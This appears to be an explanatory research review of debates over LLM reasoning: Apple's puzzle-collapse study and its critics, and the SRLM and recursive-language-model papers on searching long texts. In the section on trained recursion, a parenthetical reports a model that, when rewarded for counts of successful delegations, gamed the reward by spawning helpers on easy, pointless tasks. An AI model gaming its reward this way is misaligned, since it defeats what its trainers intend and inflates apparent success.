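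The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on hard ones. Claude with reasoning was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) but began to fail at eight (255 moves).

As puzzles got harder, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of steps until about the point where they began to fail, then wrote shorter ones, despite having plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude could make around 100 correct Hanoi moves in a row, yet it went wrong after about four moves of a three-pair River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The researchers suspected that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training.

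### The objections to the puzzle results

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the collapse came from the design of the experiments. Claude Opus wrote most of the comment.

#### Did the models run out of room?

A Tower of Hanoi solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000, which is over the token limit. A failure at 13 disks therefore shouldn't count against a model's reasoning.

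But the models failed much earlier. The final list of moves for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen's first version assumed that a model had to write out the complete list again at every step, which put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this. The first version also gave 5 tokens per move in the text but used 10 in the formula. Lawsen acknowledged that the corrected limit of 12 to 13 disks is well above the collapse.

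Lawsen then argued that the models were choosing to stop early, and quoted one that had broken off a solution "to avoid making this too long". That may well explain some of the shrinking effort, but not the many wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found. With eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40. The Apple researchers have the stronger argument on this point, but they still dropped every Hanoi puzzle with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.

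#### Is the collapse just many small slips?

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles ($0.99^{31}$), 8% of eight-disk puzzles ($0.99^{255}$) and almost no ten-disk ones. So a constant error rate per move can look like a sudden collapse, even if the way the model reasons hasn't changed.

Shojaee and colleagues replied by running DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness in its choice of tokens switched off. It still collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% with randomness. This rules out bad luck in picking tokens, but a model can make slips without randomness too. Their better evidence is that Claude solved almost all five-disk puzzles, though an error rate high enough to cause a first mistake around move 40 would have made it fail about half of them. Slips can also hardly explain a failure four moves into River Crossing. The error rate seems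 to rise as the puzzles grow.

#### Puzzles with no solution

The critics were right about River Crossing. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, and the first version of the paper counted those cases as failures. The revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues maintain that the finding still holds, because the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, where a solution exists.

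Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both disputed puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with mixed results for both sides. Models still had trouble at around eight disks when the researchers had them solve Hanoi in stages, so output length was not the only problem. In River Crossing, models handled more than 100 pairs once the team used only solvable cases. But puzzles with that many pairs can be solved only if the boat holds at least four people, which makes them easy: two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and this repeats until everyone is over. The result shows that a long solution isn't necessarily a hard one, but it doesn't undo the failures at three pairs.

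#### The ban on code

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks. Nearly all the attempts succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for a reliable figure. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) made a related argument in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*. They accepted that performance drops sharply but attributed this to features of the experiment, and called the problem an "agentic gap".

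Shojaee and colleagues answered that programs for these puzzles are standard and probably in the training data, so writing one proves little. They compared a model that writes such a program to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam. Their objection is reasonable, but it also applies to their own test. If a model has memorized the method, writing out 255 moves mostly tests how accurately it follows a procedure.

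One of their own experiments supports the same conclusion. They put the solution method for Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, and performance did not improve. Critics suggested that the models already knew this famous method, so the researchers repeated the test with the less familiar Checker Jumping and got the same result. At least in these two puzzles, the models' difficulty seems to be carrying out long procedures exactly. This weakness matters to anyone relying on such a model without tools, but it is narrower than the "fundamental" limit on reasoning that the paper suggests.

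### The claims in late 2026

*GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, defines logical reasoning as the use of logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, a requirement meant to exclude memorized solutions. By that definition, the view that LLMs can't reason is no longer tenable for the best models. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The training data contained no solution to copy. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and after several independent checks the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude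 far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The model had help, but matching patterns from old solutions is not a plausible explanation of its contribution.

The criticism of judging models by a single score has held up much better. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. This is broadly the problem described in *GSM-Symbolic*. However, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so most of the errors weren't failures of logic.

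### Alizadeh's own views

Alizadeh appears not to have discussed AI reasoning or AI risk in any public post, talk or interview. Mirzadeh discussed the first paper at length in a podcast episode, Machine Learning Street Talk's *GSMSymbolic paper* (2025). That interview and any public comments by Farajtabar are evidence of their own opinions, not Alizadeh's. Co-writing a paper is some evidence that a person agrees with its conclusions, but six people can agree on a text and still interpret it differently.

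Inferring a position on extinction risk from these papers would be a particular mistake, because neither paper's experiments test an argument about it. Those arguments mostly concern systems far more capable than the ones Apple tested, so a model's failure on an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle in 2025 is weak evidence for or against them.

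## The 2026 study of how models search long texts

Alizadeh's March 2026 paper with Shojaee, Cho and Farajtabar uses a method that relies entirely on models writing code to search long texts. The models in the puzzle tests had to write out every move without using code. A model's context window is the largest amount of text it can take in at once, about 272,000 tokens for GPT-5. Models often lose track of details well before the window is full, a problem researchers call context rot.

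How much models struggle with long texts depends on the task. The best models can now reliably find one hidden phrase in a million tokens, as Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) note in *Recursive Language Models*, but they struggle with far shorter texts when the answer depends on nearly every line.

### Recursive Language Models

Zhang and colleagues proposed keeping the text out of the context window. Their Recursive Language Model (RLM) is a procedure built around an ordinary LLM and needs no extra training. It stores the text as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest. The model writes code to search the text or print part of it, receives a shortened version of the output, and repeats this until it has an answer.

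The code can also call a language model on any piece of the text. Because it can do this inside a loop, a few lines of code may launch thousands of these recursive calls. (In the standard version the called model is an ordinary LLM that can't make further calls, so "recursive" is a generous name. When GPT-5 writes the code, the calls go to the cheaper GPT-5-mini.)

OOLONG, one of the benchmarks, shows what the calls are for. Its text is a long list of questions, such as "What is one of the languages of the Sioux?", and the model may have to work out whether questions about an "entity" are more common than questions asking for a description. A keyword search can't do that because the labels aren't in the text, so something has to read and classify each line.

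### How SRLM chooses among eight attempts

An RLM makes one attempt, so a bad search term early on can ruin the answer. Alizadeh and colleagues proposed SRLM (Self-Reflective Program Search for Long Context), a method that makes several attempts and chooses among them.

The model attempts the question eight times independently, and writes a different program each time. At every step it also has to state its confidence as a percentage. SRLM then takes the most common of the eight answers and discards every program that gave a different one. It scores the remaining programs by

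$$s = \left(\sum_t \log\frac{\nu_t}{100}\right) \times L$$

where $\nu_t$ is the stated confidence at step $t$ and $L$ is the total number of tokens the model wrote. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so $s$ is never above zero, and the program with the value nearest zero wins. (The paper also describes "lower values" as better, which conflicts with its own formula and is presumably a slip.)

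Suppose one program took two steps at 90% confidence and used 1,000 tokens, for a score of $2 \times \log 0.9 \times 1{,}000 \approx -211$. Another took two steps at 95% confidence and used 3,000 tokens, for a score of about $-308$. SRLM chooses the first, although the model was less confident in it, because the score also penalizes length, and models tend to write more when they are unsure.

The formula has some odd properties. Each extra step adds a negative term, so a program with many steps scores lower even before the multiplication by length. A program that reports 100% confidence at every step gets a perfect score of zero, however long it runs.

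A bigger puzzle is that, by the paper's definitions, all the programs that survive the vote have the same answer, so it shouldn't matter which one SRLM picks. The score can change the result only when two or more answers tie for first place, or when the method counts slightly different answers as the same. Ties may be fairly common with eight attempts at a hard question. Still, in the method as written, the result depends mostly on the vote, a standard technique called self-consistency.

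### Results

Alizadeh and colleagues tested SRLM with GPT-5 and with Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. They used three of the benchmarks from the RLM paper and reran RLM themselves. BrowseComp+ has 150 questions, each of which needs evidence from several of 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million tokens in all). The OOLONG test has 50 questions on texts of 131,000 tokens, and CodeQA has 50 multiple-choice questions about software projects. These are the scores, in percent:

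| Method | Qwen, CodeQA | Qwen, BrowseComp+ | Qwen, OOLONG | GPT-5, CodeQA | GPT-5, BrowseComp+ | GPT-5, OOLONG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| RLM, no recursive calls | 53.8 | 36.3 | 39.1 | 65.2 | 89.7 | 50.5 |
| RLM | 59.8 | 37.1 | 45.7 | 59.5 | 86.0 | 53.0 |
| SRLM, no recursive calls | 59.0 | 50.1 | 45.9 | 74.1 | 94.6 | 60.7 |
| SRLM | 64.9 | 59.7 | 51.8 | 68.9 | 92.4 | 65.5 |

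The zeros are there because the documents don't fit in either model's context window.

The abstract reports an improvement of "up to 22%" over RLM. That figure is Qwen's gain in percentage points on BrowseComp+, from 37.1% to 59.7%, and is the largest of twelve such comparisons. The other gains range from 4.9 to 13.8 points, including a rise from 53.0% to 65.5% for GPT-5 on OOLONG. With either method, GPT-5 did better without recursive calls on two of the three tests.

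The team also tested about 650 OOLONG questions, on texts from 1,000 tokens to several million, and all 503 questions of LongBench-v2, the benchmark that includes CodeQA. Below 131,000 tokens, RLM often did worse than the model alone, while SRLM usually did better. SRLM's advantage grew with length. The RLM results conflict somewhat with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose RLM with GPT-5 consistently beat GPT-5 alone beyond about 16,000 tokens. They used a different mix of tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement.

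Recursive calls were more useful for code and structured data, where the answer is usually in a particular place, than for long documents and dialogue histories, where the model has to combine evidence from throughout the text. SRLM's gains were more even across these types of task.

On texts of 131,000 tokens or more, the vote, the stated confidence and the length each did worse alone than the full method. Neither high confidence nor a short attempt reliably meant a correct answer. Accuracy tended to be highest where these two signals agreed, which is some evidence for combining them. But the formula gives them little influence after the vote, so it would help to know how often they changed an answer.

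### What eight attempts cost

Apple's comparison gives RLM and SRLM "the same time budget", meaning elapsed time. The eight attempts run in parallel, so the user waits about as long as for one. But running all eight still costs more than running one, and the paper doesn't report token use or dollar cost.

In the RLM paper, Zhang and colleagues paid an average of $0.99 per BrowseComp+ question for GPT-5 with recursive calls. At that price, SRLM's eight attempts would cost roughly $8 per question, and in Apple's tests SRLM raised the score from 86.0% to 92.4%. Without recursive calls, the average cost was $0.44, or about $3.50 for eight attempts. That may be worth it for an important question, but it isn't the same budget as a single attempt in any ordinary sense. The approach is also unusual for Alizadeh, whose earlier papers were mostly about getting the same answer with less computation.

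The number of questions is a problem as well. A score of 65% on 50 questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{50}} \approx 0.067$$

or nearly 7 points. If the two runs were independent, GPT-5's gain of 12.5 points on OOLONG would be only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference. (Both methods answered the same questions, so a comparison question by question could be more sensitive.) Qwen's gain on BrowseComp+ is about four times its standard error and is very unlikely to be luck. SRLM also came out ahead in all twelve comparisons. So the improvement is probably real, but its size on any one of the 50-question tests is uncertain.

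### Does recursion matter?

Alizadeh and colleagues also concluded that recursion "is not the primary driver" of RLM's performance. Their best evidence is that most of the gain came without recursive calls. On CodeQA, Qwen's score rose from 20.0% alone to 53.8% when it could search the text with code, and recursive calls added another 6 points.

They also point out that SRLM without recursive calls can match or beat RLM with them. This is a weaker argument, since SRLM gets eight attempts and RLM gets only one. When both sides get eight attempts, recursive calls help in four of the six cases in the table above.

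Zhang and colleagues agree that access through code is what makes very long texts manageable. They claim a strong benefit from recursive calls mainly for dense tasks such as OOLONG, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Here is the change in RLM's score from adding recursive calls, in percentage points, as each team measured it:

| Model and test | Zhang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
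|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp+ | +3.3 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | +20.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen, CodeQA | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| Qwen, BrowseComp+ | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen, OOLONG | +4.5 | +6.6 |

The teams got opposite signs in four of the six cases, about what we would expect if most of these differences were noise. Apple's finding that recursion hurts GPT-5 on two tests therefore deserves little weight. The exception is OOLONG, where both teams found a gain with both models, though the gains for GPT-5 differed greatly in size.

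Recursion helped most on OOLONG-Pairs, a task that Apple's paper doesn't include. It asks about pairs of entries, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. GPT-5 scored 43.9% without recursive calls, 58.0% with one level of them, and 76.0% with three levels, where a called model can make calls of its own. The benchmark has only 20 questions, and Qwen did not show a similar improvement. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen's trouble with deeper recursion to its frequent coding errors, which spread to the models it calls.

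#### Models without special training

An independent test gives Apple's side some support. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, ran RLM with two other open models on 20 questions per test, once each. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% by itself, 60.0% as an RLM and 55.0% with a second level of recursion. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0%, 42.1% and 33.7% in the same three setups. The 0% is misleading because DeepSeek had found answers but put them in the wrong format.

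RLM also hurt performance on a simple search that both models had done perfectly without it. With two levels, DeepSeek's average time on that search rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. When asked for the "magic numbers" hidden in a text, DeepSeek once ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence both for and against recursion. On 199 OOLONG questions with GPT-5, RLM scored 64.4%, a coding agent without recursion scored 71.8%, and the team's own recursive system scored 81.4%. In that system, the main agent writes a script that launches other full agents, each with its own files and tools, whereas an RLM makes bare model calls. Recursion may therefore work better when the helpers are more capable. However, the team took the two lower scores from another group's paper, their system differs from the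 coding agent in more than recursion, and they didn't measure its cost.

#### Models trained to recurse

Apple tested models that had never practiced delegating work, and this is probably the main limit on its conclusion. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained small models by trial and error to hand parts of a task to copies of themselves. On one test they also rewarded a model for the share of its delegated tasks that succeeded. (When they tried rewarding the number of successes, the model launched crowds of helpers on easy, pointless tasks.)

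The researchers compared the recursive models with models trained to work alone. On OOLONG-Real, a set of questions about very long game transcripts, the recursive models had an average score of 0.320, compared with 0.203 for the models working alone. On 50 difficult web research questions, they succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 24%. But the recursive models were 14 and 18 times slower on these two tests. The transcripts were also too long for the context window used in training, so the model working alone had learned to rely on keyword tricks.

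The team's third test avoids that problem. The models had to craft items from recipes in a game, and the context window was big enough for every task. On the hardest tasks, recursion raised success from 20% to 88% and cut the time by more than half, because the helpers could work in parallel. This is good evidence that recursion can be the main source of a gain, although it doesn't show this for searching a long text.

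*Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) uses a task closer to Apple's. Sandlund trained a small Qwen model that could process only 8,000 tokens at a time and had two tools, one to read a section of the text and one to call a copy of itself. On OOLONG texts of 320,000 tokens, it scored 47%, about the same as GPT-5.4 with the whole text in its context window (48%). At 160,000 tokens it was 9 points behind, but with 30 questions at each length, neither figure is precise. Models without the training used the same tools badly. GPT-5.4 sometimes passed the entire original question to a copy of itself, and Claude Opus 4.6 called so many copies that a 100-question test cost $300.

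#### What the proofs cover

Recursion also has mathematical support. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved that a model whose active context is limited to size $S$ can call itself to solve any problem that takes up to $2^{O(S)}$ steps. A model that writes all its reasoning in one sequence would need a context about as long as the whole computation. Each recursive call starts with a clean context and returns only its answer, so intermediate work does not accumulate in the context.

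This proof doesn't refute Apple's finding. It may require an enormous number of levels of recursion, whereas Apple tested one. It also concerns how much room a model has to work through a problem, not how it finds information. The paper containing the proof notes that when the answer is hidden in a long input, recursion helps only once the model has found the relevant part.

The related paper *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on the same reasoning with and without separate contexts. With enough data, they did about equally well on familiar problems. On problems longer than those in training, the ordinary model's accuracy collapsed, while the recursive model stayed accurate because it couldn't learn shortcuts from text outside the current subproblem. These experiments also didn't involve searching long documents.

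Apple's claim is therefore reasonable for untrained models that search for scattered facts with one level of recursion, but doubtful as a general statement about recursion. None of the later studies compares a recursive model with a non-recursive one that has the same dollar budget and uses it for extra attempts and a vote among the answers. That comparison would best settle the question.
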